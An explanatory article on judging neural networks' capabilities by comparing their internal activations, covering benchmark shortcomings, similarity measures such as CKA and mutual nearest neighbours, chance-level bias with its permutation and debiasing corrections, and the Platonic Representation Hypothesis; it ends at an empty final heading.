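# Comparing the capabilities of neural networks through their internal representations

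## What benchmarks supply and an internal comparison must replace

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. People usually compare two networks from the outside, by giving both the same questions and counting the right answers. They can also compare them from the inside, by recording the numbers that the layers compute and measuring how alike they are. Researchers began doing this with modern networks in the mid-2010s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), and the methods have multiplied since. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes more than fifty measures of how alike two networks are, some based on their outputs and others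 on their internal layers.

Most of this work aims to explain how networks learn, for instance what changes when a network gets deeper. A separate and less settled question is whether internal measurements can also show what a network can do, and so partly replace tests.

### How a benchmark makes two models comparable

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the results. A typical example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test whose scores AI companies formerly reported with most new models. It has 500 problems, each based on an issue report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives the text of the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code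 and pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Suppose one model solves 60 percent of the problems in a benchmark and another solves 75 percent. The two scores are comparable because both models were given the same problems and marked by the same rule, and because the scale is ordered, with higher scores being better. The comparison does not depend on how the models work internally.

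A score still differs from a capability, which is what a model can do on a class of tasks under stated conditions. The score depends on those conditions. On its *SWE-bench Verified* results page, the research organisation Epoch AI uses only the 484 problems it could validate on its own infrastructure. Epoch AI also notes a significant upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands, so the same model could score differently before and after the upgrade.

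Benchmark items can also be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after auditing 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and finding material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. OpenAI also found that every leading model it probed could reproduce some of the published fixes or problem texts, a sign that they had been in the training data. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI later reported that leading models' scores on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and it has since audited that benchmark as well. Much of the practical appeal of an internal measurement is that it would have no answer key to leak.

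### What a researcher finds inside

Suppose two language models, A and B, each process the words "dog", "wolf", "cat" and "jellyfish", the same four animals Quanta Magazine uses. When A processes "dog", every neuron in a given layer computes one number. The list of these numbers is the layer's activation for that input, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The layer's representation is the map from inputs to these points. In practice it is a table, which Klabunde and colleagues write as a matrix *R* with *N* rows, one per input, and *D* columns, one per neuron.

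An internal comparison can give both models the same text, as a benchmark does, but the activations it records may not correspond between models. Suppose model A has 24 layers of 1,000 neurons each and model B has 40 layers of 3,000. Layer 12 is halfway through A but less than a third of the way through B, so matching layers by number makes little sense. Whichever layers a researcher picks, the table of activations, with one column per neuron, has 1,000 columns for A and 3,000 for B, so the researcher can't subtract one table from the other.

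Even if A and B had equal widths, their inner columns would have no agreed meaning, whereas the output column for "cat" in an image classifier means "cat" in every such network. Training starts from random values, and nothing in it assigns a particular function to a particular position, so neuron 12 might respond to animals in A and to punctuation in B. A two-neuron example with invented numbers shows how misleading a column-by-column comparison can be. In it, A′ is a copy of A with the two neurons swapped, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections.

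| Input | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | A′, neuron 1 | A′, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| wolf | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| cat | 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| jellyfish | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

A and A′ produce identical outputs for every possible input, yet their columns differ almost everywhere. The distances between rows are the same. For example, in both networks "dog" lies 1 unit from "wolf", 2 from "cat" and 5 from "jellyfish". Most internal comparison relies on this observation, although separately trained networks differ by far more than a reshuffle.

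Networks that behave alike may have quite different representations, so two senses of "similar" need separate names. Functional similarity is how alike two networks' outputs or task performance are. Representational similarity is how alike their activations are on the same inputs, according to some stated measure. Much of the literature calls representational similarity "alignment", a use of the word that does not refer to human values.

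Single neurons are often the wrong unit to study. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the vision network InceptionV1, describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper prefers to describe the network in terms of features. A feature is a direction in a layer's activation space, that is, a weighted combination of neurons (sometimes just one neuron) that responds to an identifiable property of the input. Model A might have a direction for "pet", along which "dog" and "cat" have large values and "wolf" does not. A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, simple detectors of lines and curves feed more refined curve detectors, and the weights between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation are arranged in the shape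 of the curve.

### Three proposed bridges

Olah and colleagues speculate that analogous features and circuits develop across different models and tasks, a claim called universality. If they are right, a researcher could look for the "pet" direction in both model A and model B and compare the two directions.

Similarity scores compare the geometry of the representations rather than their individual parts. The researcher checks whether networks A and B both place "dog" near "wolf" and far from "jellyfish". Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) states the premise that absolute coordinates differ between networks while internal geometry, such as distances, stays consistent.

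*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes further, arguing that capable networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a common representation, a shared statistical model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses the role of scale in the hypothesis, which predicts that representations of different kinds of data become more alike as networks grow.

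Of these proposals, the Platonic one bears most directly on capability, because if models are converging on a common representation, researchers could measure each model's progress by how close it is to that representation. The proposal is also heavily disputed. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who has advised three of the paper's four authors, told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong.

### Five requirements

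To replace a benchmark, an internal comparison must provide the five things a benchmark provides: a correspondence between the models, a meaningful zero, an order from less to more capable, invariance to changes that do not affect ability, and predictive value on models that were not used to build the measure.

*Correspondence* covers more than matching neurons. Researchers must also choose which layer of A to compare with which layer of B, which inputs to use and how to compare the resulting tables, and each choice can change the result. Klabunde and colleagues note that different measures can give materially different results for the same pair of models. Two models may also look alike on four animal names but not on four legal terms, and there is no standard list of inputs as there is with a benchmark.

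A *meaningful zero* is the score that two unrelated models would get. Benchmarks usually have one: guessing on a test with four options per question gives about 25 percent. For similarity scores this level is often unknown, and it can shift with factors unrelated to the models' content. For example, one measure in the survey rotates one representation as closely as possible onto the other and reports the remaining distance. Klabunde and colleagues show that for two random representations this distance grows with the number of dimensions. Even a familiar scale can mislead, since two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 may seem nearly identical but are 18 degrees apart. A score of 0.6 between A and B may therefore indicate strong similarity, or it may be what any two networks of that width would get.

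The most basic difficulty with similarity scores is establishing *order*, meaning which model is better. The common scores are symmetric, so the score of A with B equals the score of B with A. If a rule concluded from a score of 0.6 that the first model is better, swapping the labels would leave the score unchanged and make the rule favour the other model. The same score is compatible with A being better, B being better, or both being equally good by different means. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) point out in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* that two models can indeed reach the same performance with significantly different representations. They also complain that most methods return a single number, with no indication of what makes the two networks alike or unlike.

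Asymmetric measures can compare two networks' activations, but they do not show which network is more capable. For example, a linear regression may predict network B's activations well from network A's, but predict poorly in the other direction. This would show that A's activations contain most of the information in B's, but not that A is better at any task, because the additional information in A may be irrelevant to the task.

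Models A and B can be ranked by their similarity to a third model, C, which is known to be strong. If A scores 0.7 with C and B scores 0.5, then A ranks higher. Huh and colleagues did something close to this when they scored language models by their similarity to a vision model, DINOv2, and plotted the scores against benchmark results. This method assumes that similarity to C goes with ability, and somebody must first have established that C is strong, normally with a benchmark. A model that surpassed C by representing things differently would also get a lower score for doing so. In another comparison, Huh and colleagues used benchmark results directly. They grouped 78 vision models by their performance on a set of visual tasks and then measured how similar the models in each group were.

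*Indifference* means that a measure should ignore differences that don't affect ability, so A and A′ should get a perfect score. Researchers disagree about how far this should extend, for instance whether a measure should ignore only reshuffling and rotation or also any linear stretching that the next layer could undo. A measure that ignores too much will treat networks as equal when they are not. Klabunde and colleagues give an extreme example. If a measure that ignores the order of columns were applied to outputs instead of activations, it would count a confident "cat" and a confident "dog" as the same answer.

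*Predictive value* has to be tested on models that the researchers did not use to build the measure. With enough layers, inputs and formulas to choose from, they can easily find a combination that tracks benchmark scores across twenty known models but may still misrank a new one. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that representational and functional measures cannot be expected to correlate in general.

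### Access to activations

A benchmark requires only black-box access, which means the tester sends questions and reads the answers without needing to know anything else about the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts this as one advantage of black-box access, because the same procedure works on any model and the auditor does not need to be a specialist in how the model works.

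Every internal comparison needs the model's activations, and outsiders rarely get them for the leading commercial models. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, observed that recent audits of the most advanced systems had relied mainly on sending queries and reading outputs. Developers have reason to limit access, because *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust a network) make it easier to reverse-engineer a model and perhaps to recover its weights. Developers can lower this risk by having evaluators work on their premises, or through an interface that returns activations but keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Without such an arrangement, outside researchers can examine the internals only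 of models whose weights are public, and for the rest they depend on what the developers choose to measure and publish.

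## How the similarity of two networks' activations is calculated

Researchers calculate a similarity score from two networks' recorded activations in six steps. They choose inputs, pool over tokens, choose layers, build two tables of activations, apply a measure and summarise the results over layers. The score depends on the measure, but also on the number of inputs and the way of summarising, either of which can produce a high score for networks that have nothing in common.

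### From inputs to two tables

Both networks must process the same inputs or paired inputs. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić used pairs in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* because they compared language models with vision models, and a language model can't process a photograph. Following the procedure of Huh and colleagues, they used 1,024 images with accompanying text from a dataset based on Wikipedia. The vision models received the images and the language models received the text, so row 17 of one table and row 17 of the other come from the same pair.

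A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. A text of 30 tokens therefore gives 30 lists, but the table has only one row for each text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić averaged the lists over the tokens. For vision models, they used the list at the class token, an extra position that serves as a summary of the whole image. Such pooling discards information, so two networks can look similar after it even if their activations differ from token to token.

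Researchers can't tell from layer numbers which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compute a similarity score for every pair of layers, one from each network. For networks of 24 and 40 layers, this gives 960 scores. They then report a single summary, such as the highest score.

Let *X* and *Y* be the activation tables for one pair of layers, each with *n* rows, one per input. The number of columns, *d*, is the width of the layer. Before comparing the tables, researchers usually centre them by subtracting each column's average from its entries. Adding 5 units to a neuron's activation on every input then doesn't affect the comparison.

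### Centered kernel alignment

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. CKA starts from how similar the inputs are to one another inside each network. For each pair of inputs, the researcher calculates the dot product of the two activations by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The dot product is large when both activations are large and point the same way, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The first network's dot products fill a similarity table *K* = *XX*ᵀ, and the second's fill *L* = *YY*ᵀ, where each row of *X* or *Y* is that network's activation for one of the *n* inputs. Both tables have *n* rows and *n* columns, even if one network is far wider than the other.

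Linear CKA is then

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ / (‖*K*‖ · ‖*L*‖) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

Here ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe the result as the cosine of the angle between the two similarity tables. It ranges from 0 to 1. The right-hand form gives the same number from products between columns (neurons) and is easier to calculate by hand. Statisticians know linear CKA on centred tables as the RV coefficient. Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another measure of closeness, such as the RBF kernel, which falls off with distance at a rate the researcher sets.

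An example with invented numbers shows what affects CKA. Model A has two neurons. On four inputs, the first neuron's activations are *u* = (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from vehicles, and the second's are *v* = (1, −1, 1, −1), which separates large things from small ones. Model C has the same two features, but *u* is multiplied by 10. Model D has *u* but not *v*, because its second neuron outputs 0 on all four inputs.

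| Input | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| elephant | 1, 1 | 10, 1 | 1, 0 |
| mouse | 1, −1 | 10, −1 | 1, 0 |
| lorry | −1, 1 | −10, 1 | −1, 0 |
| bicycle | −1, −1 | −10, −1 | −1, 0 |

The columns are already centred, *u* and *v* are uncorrelated, and each has a dot product of 4 with itself. So *A*ᵀ*A* has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its norm is √32, or about 5.66. *C*ᵀ*C* has 400 and 4, with norm 400.02, and *C*ᵀ*A* has 40 and 4, whose squares add up to 1,616. For D, the only entry that is not zero is a 4, both in *D*ᵀ*D* and in *D*ᵀ*A*. The scores are

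CKA(A, C) = 1,616 / (5.66 × 400.02) ≈ 0.714

CKA(A, D) = 16 / (5.66 × 4) ≈ 0.707.

The scores are nearly equal, even though a later layer could recover size perfectly from the second neuron of C but could not distinguish an elephant from a mouse in D. CKA between C and D is 0.99995. The difference barely registers because the formula squares each feature's variance. In C, *u* has 100 times the variance of *v*, so it contributes 10,000 times as much to ‖*C*ᵀ*C*‖². A network can therefore lose a low-variance feature with almost no change in CKA, even if a benchmark depends on that feature.

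### Other measures

The mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour score, or mKNN, uses only each input's closest companions. For input *i*, let *N*ₓ(*i*) be the *k* inputs with the nearest activations in the first network, and *N*ᵧ(*i*) the *k* nearest in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

mKNN(*X*, *Y*) = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ |*N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*.

If an input's ten nearest neighbours in one network include four of its ten nearest in the other, that input contributes 0.4 to the score. With *k* = 1, C and D get a perfect score, because in both the elephant's nearest neighbour is the mouse and the lorry's is the bicycle. The survey by Lu and colleagues also defines a different method with a similar name, "mutual nearest neighbors", which matches points from two sets and requires distances between the sets.

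Two variants of mKNN appear in the literature on convergence. Cycle-kNN counts each input that has a neighbour in one network whose own neighbours in the other network include that input. CKNNA uses a formula like CKA's, but its numerator includes only pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both networks.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first network's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with those before, and averages the correlations. A and C score a perfect 1. A and D do too, because the average covers only as many correlations as the smaller representation has dimensions, and D has one. A variant called SVCCA first discards the directions with the least variance. If it is set to keep 99 percent of the variance, it drops *v* from C, because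 *u* alone accounts for at least that much, and so treats C exactly like D. Another variant, PWCCA, gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original activations.

Linear regression does distinguish the two cases. The researcher predicts every neuron of A from the neurons of the other network and records the share of variance explained. This share is 1 when predicting from C and 0.5 when predicting from D. In the other direction, A's neurons predict D's perfectly.

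Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two networks' activations after one set is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. It is 18 from A to C but only 2 from A to D, so C is farther from A by this measure, even though C kept all the information and D did not.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, first measures the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs within each network, such as the distance between their activations. It then computes a rank correlation between the two networks' lists of dissimilarities. A high score means that pairs far apart in one network tend to be far apart in the other.

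### Which differences a measure ignores

These measures disagree because they ignore different transformations of the activations. A rotation turns all the points together without changing the distances between them. Rotations here include reflections and swaps of neurons. Uniform rescaling multiplies every activation by the same number. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions more than others, but it can't shrink any direction to zero. The change from A to C is an invertible linear map, but the change from A to D is not.

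| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform rescaling | Ignores any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| mKNN | yes | yes | no |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear regression | yes | yes | only in the network that supplies the predictors |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no | no |
| RSA | depends on the dissimilarity | yes | no |

In RSA, rotating a network's activations doesn't change the straight-line distances between them, but it generally changes the correlation distance, a common choice. Correlation distance subtracts each input's average activation over the neurons, and a rotation changes that average.

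Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore only rotation and uniform rescaling, not every invertible linear map, even though the next layer's weights can undo any such map. They rely partly on a theorem about layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score to every such layer whose activations are linearly independent across inputs. With four inputs and four independent columns of activations, for example, a weighted sum of the columns can reproduce any four values. An invertible linear map can therefore turn any such table into any other, so the measure cannot distinguish them. This problem arises in practice because some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are examples in the training set.

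Another argument against measures that ignore stretching is based on how networks train. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns first along the directions in which the activations vary most, so stretching the activations changes what a network learns from them. Networks with different random starting weights also develop similar high-variance directions, and a measure that ignores stretching cannot detect this similarity.

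The argument from training is good evidence that variance matters for learning. It is weaker for a finished network, because the next layer can compensate for the stretched feature in C with a smaller weight. The difference between A and C might matter for what a network can still learn, but the difference between A and D should matter far more to someone who wants to know what it can do now. Linear CKA gives nearly the same score to both pairs.

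### Chance level

Two tables of pure noise do not generally get a CKA of 0. Suppose that *X* and *Y* each consist of *n* rows and *d* columns of independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Each diagonal entry of *K* is an input's dot product with itself, a sum of *d* squares, and comes to about *d*. Each other entry is a sum of *d* products with random signs, so it averages 0 and its square averages *d*. The same holds for *L*. In the numerator of CKA only the diagonals add up, while the denominator contains everything:

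⟨*K*, *L*⟩ ≈ *nd*² and ‖*K*‖ · ‖*L*‖ ≈ *nd*² + *n*²*d*,

so CKA ≈ *nd*² / (*nd*² + *n*²*d*) = *d* / (*n* + *d*).

With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, unrelated noise scores about 0.80. With ten times as many inputs, it would score about 0.29. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a version of the formula for networks of unequal width. By that formula, noise with 4,096 dimensions in one network and 1,024 in the other would score about 0.63 on 1,024 inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes the chance level as growing with *d*/*n*, which is accurate only when the layer has far fewer dimensions than there are inputs.

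In Gröger, Wen and Brbić's comparison of vision and language models, the widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. Two tables of noise would score about 0.16 at the narrowest width and about 0.89 at the widest. Neurons in a real network are correlated, so a layer behaves like noise with fewer columns. Its chance level is therefore usually lower than the formula gives, but still rises with width. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić compared vision networks of different sizes from the same two families on the same 1,024 images, the score that counted as chance had a correlation of 0.88 with the networks' combined width.

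Width also inflates the scores of networks that do have something in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove this for pairs of activation tables that contain a shared signal plus independent noise. With the number of inputs fixed, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, no matter how weak the shared signal is. Pairs of bigger models can therefore score higher than pairs of smaller ones only because their layers are wider.

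The chance level of mKNN does not depend on width. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's *k* neighbours in one network is no more likely than any of the other *n* − 1 inputs to be among its *k* neighbours in the second. The expected score is therefore *k*/(*n* − 1), which is about 0.01 for *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024. Researchers can use the same *k* for every model, whereas width is set by the architecture.

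RSA also stays near 0 for noise at any width, because it leaves out the comparison of each input with itself that inflates CKA.

### The best of many layer pairs

Taking the highest score over all pairs of layers introduces a separate error, because a deeper model has more pairs and so more chances of a high score by luck. Even between unrelated networks, the scores of individual pairs vary around the chance level, and the highest of 960 scores will be further above that level than the highest of 16.

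*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that the expected maximum chance score over *M* layer pairs is at most μ + 3σ√(log *M*), where μ is the average chance score and σ measures how much chance scores vary. The proof assumes that high scores are about as rare as in a bell curve. The bound holds even though neighbouring layers resemble each other. This resemblance makes the actual inflation smaller, because 960 pairs of similar layers amount to fewer than 960 independent draws. The inflation is also proportional to σ, so it matters little where chance scores hardly vary.

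Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so the similarity expected by chance is higher for each pair of layers, and there are more pairs from which to pick the best.

### Correcting a score by shuffling

Gröger, Wen and Brbić correct both errors with a permutation test, which estimates the chance level from the activations. For a single pair of layers, the test works as follows.

1. Compute the score of *X* and *Y* in the ordinary way.
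2. Shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that the text about a lighthouse now sits opposite the picture of a frog, and compute the score again. Repeat this *K* times, with a new shuffle each time. (The *K* here is a count, not the similarity table.)
3. Put the *K* shuffled scores and the real one in order and read off a threshold τ near the top. With 200 shuffles and a significance level of 5 percent, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores from the bottom.
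4. If the real score is no higher than τ, set the calibrated score to 0. Otherwise calculate (score − τ) / (1 − τ), so that a perfect score remains 1.

They also report a *p*-value, the share of the 201 scores, including the real score, that are at least as high as the real score. Shuffling changes only how the inputs are paired and leaves each network's width, correlations between neurons and distribution of activations unchanged. Any remaining similarity therefore cannot come from the two networks responding alike to the same input.

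When the reported score is the highest among many layer pairs, it must be compared with the highest scores from shuffled data. The researcher applies the same shuffle to all the layers of the second network, computes the scores for all the layer pairs, and keeps the highest. Repeating this with many different shuffles shows what maximum scores arise by chance. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best doesn't work, because the selection again favours lucky pairs.

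In the Gaussian case, the correction approximately recovers the true CKA. Suppose two noisy tables share part of their content and would have a CKA of 0.25 given unlimited inputs. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, the same reasoning that gave the chance level of 0.80 gives an expected raw score of (4,096 + 0.25 × 1,024) / 5,120 = 0.85. The calibrated score is then about (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25. In practice it is slightly lower, because τ is a little above the average chance score. A raw score of 0.6 between layers with this chance level would become 0.

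*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* supports this with synthetic tests. Gröger, Wen and Brbić generated unrelated tables with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, using both Gaussian noise and noise with frequent extreme values. Raw CKA rose with width while the calibrated scores stayed at zero, and the test falsely detected similarity in at most 5 percent of cases. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. Where noise overwhelmed the signal, raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores were near zero.

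The test of depth used pairs of simulated models made of random noise, with between 2 and 128 layers each and eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The highest raw CKA across layer pairs rose with the number of layers, but the score calibrated on maxima did not. Calibrating each layer pair separately still left some inflation.

Calibration takes little computation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić recommend at least 200 shuffles, which took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA and 52 for mKNN on an older graphics card. The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if the data include ten frames from each of a hundred videos, the researcher has to shuffle in a way that keeps each video's frames together. Calibration gives both measures a meaningful zero, but a calibrated CKA of 0.3 and a calibrated mKNN of 0.3 do not mean the same amount of similarity. The choice of measure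 matters because, in comparisons of vision and language models, calibration largely removes the rise in CKA with capability but leaves the rise in mKNN.

### Removing the bias from CKA, and a distance without it

CKA alone has a more direct remedy. The chance score comes from the diagonals of the similarity tables, where each input is compared with itself, so one can set the diagonals to zero and adjust the centring to match. Murphy and colleagues recommend this debiased CKA. It was already available in an updated version of Kornblith and colleagues' paper, but later work had not always used it. Its scores range from −1 to 1, and unrelated data score about 0.

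The first test of debiased CKA used random numbers, comparing a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others of 10 to 250,000 columns. Raw CKA rose as the tables widened, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. The next test compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of human brain activity, where data are scarce. The brain scans covered 720 images, and a single visual area could supply around 1,000 measurements for each. Raw CKA was only slightly higher for correctly matched images than for shuffled ones. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled images and showed a small positive similarity for the matched ones in several visual areas. It also reproduced the established finding that early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas resemble its later layers. For a second kind of recording, magnetoencephalography, debiased CKA showed no similarity, although raw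 CKA had given high scores.

In synthetic tests by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, CKA calibrated by shuffling agreed closely with debiased CKA. Debiasing is simpler for comparing one pair of layers. Shuffling also works for similarity measures that have no debiasing formula, and it corrects for selecting the highest-scoring pair of layers.

Debiased CKA still isn't exactly unbiased. An unbiased estimator gives the true value on average over many random samples, even if each sample is small. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or squared Procrustes distance. CKA is a ratio, and correcting its numerator and denominator separately does not in general make the ratio correct on average. The bias can be made very small, but this often increases the estimate's random variation.

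Xiong and colleagues study a related quantity that does have an unbiased estimator. Centered Kernel Distance, or CKD, uses the same centred similarity tables as CKA but subtracts where CKA divides:

CKD² = ⟨*K*, *K*⟩ + ⟨*L*, *L*⟩ − 2⟨*K*, *L*⟩.

Here each network's dot products are averages over its neurons, and ⟨·,·⟩ is an average over pairs of inputs instead of a sum. The unbiased estimator of CKD² leaves out every term that pairs an input with itself. Within each network, it also leaves out terms that pair a neuron with itself, which corrects for recording only a sample of the neurons. This correction matters most for brains, because researchers can usually record every neuron in an artificial layer.

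The estimator's variance has an upper limit that shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow. The rate does not depend on how complex the inputs are, so similarity is not inherently harder to estimate from photographs than from simple patterns. The limit depends on the sum of 1 over the number of inputs and 1 over the number of neurons in each network, so adding inputs does little to lower the limit once there are fewer neurons than inputs. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise keeping the two numbers roughly equal. They found the predicted pattern in trained image networks and in recordings from monkeys.

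CKD changes when all of a network's activations are multiplied by the same number, a drawback that Xiong and colleagues acknowledge. In the four-input example, CKD is 49.5 between A and C and 0.5 between A and D, so C, which kept all the information, again appears more distant from A than D does. A CKD of 0 means that two networks have the same geometry, not that their similarity is at chance level. The distance between unrelated networks depends on how large their activations are, so a researcher would still need a comparison with shuffled inputs to find out whether two networks have anything in common. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that CKD is better than other measures, and they recommend using several together.

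## Theory: whether equally capable networks must be alike inside

A similarity score is evidence about ability only if ability and internal structure are correlated, and theorists disagree about how closely they are. The boldest claim of a close link is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (PRH). Huh and colleagues argue that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

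This combines two claims. One is that all strong networks represent things alike, which earlier work called the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike. The other is that what they share reflects the world that produced the data, not just an effect common to all training methods.

### Three arguments for convergence

One argument that equally capable networks should be alike inside is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, because each added task or training example rules some out. A network that only has to tell dogs from wolves could rely on snow in the background, but that wouldn't be enough if it also had to name the breed and describe the animal's posture. Huh and colleagues count next-word prediction as many tasks at once, which would put language models under strong pressure to form similar representations.

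Another argument is that larger networks should be more alike because they are more likely to reach the best representation, whatever their architecture, while small networks can't express it and settle on different approximations. This assumes that a single best representation exists and that it is roughly the same for different training objectives.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two networks with identical outputs on the training data could still have different representations. A network with a billion parameters could represent the data in a needlessly complicated way. But they argue that training favours simple solutions. Developers encourage this deliberately with methods such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, but deep networks also tend to find simple fits without any penalty. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen as networks get larger.

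Only the last argument, the preference for simplicity, narrows down how a network is arranged inside. The number of tasks and the size of the network limit what it computes, but many internal arrangements can compute the same thing. The arguments apply only to general-purpose networks. A system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do better with shortcuts that don't involve a model of reality.

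### An idealised world in which convergence is exact

Huh and colleagues mathematically derive one concrete candidate for the shared representation. They assume a world that consists of a sequence of discrete events drawn from an unknown probability distribution. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns it into a sentence. Both mappings are deterministic and one-to-one, so each event gives exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events give the same image or the same sentence.

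Some events tend to happen close together in time. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that observations *a* and *b* both occur within a short window. A contrastive learner is a network that trains on pairs of observations and has to tell positive pairs, which come from the same window, from negative pairs, which come from unrelated times. It does this using only the dot product of the two representations, *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*). The best dot product for the purpose is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive, up to an offset. This works out as

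⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)] + *c*.

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of *a* and *b*. If gulls make up 1 percent of all observations but 8 percent of those near a lighthouse, the PMI of gull and lighthouse is log 8, or about 2.1. PMI is 0 for unrelated observations and negative for those that occur together less often than chance would predict. The offset *c* must be the same for every pair, because swapping *a* and *b* changes neither the dot product nor the PMI. The equation can hold exactly only if the world is smooth enough, since not every table of numbers is a possible table of dot products. For example, no vector has a negative dot product with itself.

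Finally, because the observations are one-to-one, they only relabel the events. The image of a gull therefore occurs near the image of a lighthouse exactly as often as the sentence about the gull occurs near the sentence about the lighthouse, so the PMI is the same for images and sentences. A vision network and a language network that both reach the optimum have the same table of dot products up to a constant. Centring removes the constant, so their linear CKA is 1, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

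As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues derived representations of colours from how often colours occur together in small photographs, and compared them with those from language models trained on text. Both roughly reproduced the arrangement of colours in human perception.

The derivation shows that perfect learners have matching representations. It doesn't show that imperfect learners' representations become steadily more alike as the learners improve, which a scale of ability would require. It also covers only pairwise statistics. Suppose the events are coin flips, and every third flip comes up heads exactly when the previous two match. Any two flips are independent, so the co-occurrence statistics don't reveal the rule, but a system that knew it could predict every third flip.

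### When observations lose information

Real observations are not one-to-one. Huh and colleagues give the example of touch, which conveys an object's shape but not its colour. A red ball and a blue ball feel the same, so a network trained on touch has to represent them identically, while a vision network can keep them apart. If the vision network gives shape and colour equal variance, the two networks differ in the same way as models A and D in the earlier example, where D lacked one of A's two features. Their linear CKA is then about 0.71, however well both are trained. Language and images also leave things out, since a sentence can hardly convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no obvious picture means "I believe in the freedom of speech".

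Huh and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the representations converge fully if the inputs carry enough information and the networks are large enough. Otherwise, the representations align only up to a limit set by the information the inputs share and the capacity of each network. Huh and colleagues don't know whether this limit matters in practice. CLIP, a model trained to keep only what images and captions have in common, still does well on many purely visual tasks.

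The limit could still matter when comparing abilities, because a vision model might become less similar to a language model by learning to distinguish textures that captions never mention.

### How much agreement each claim requires

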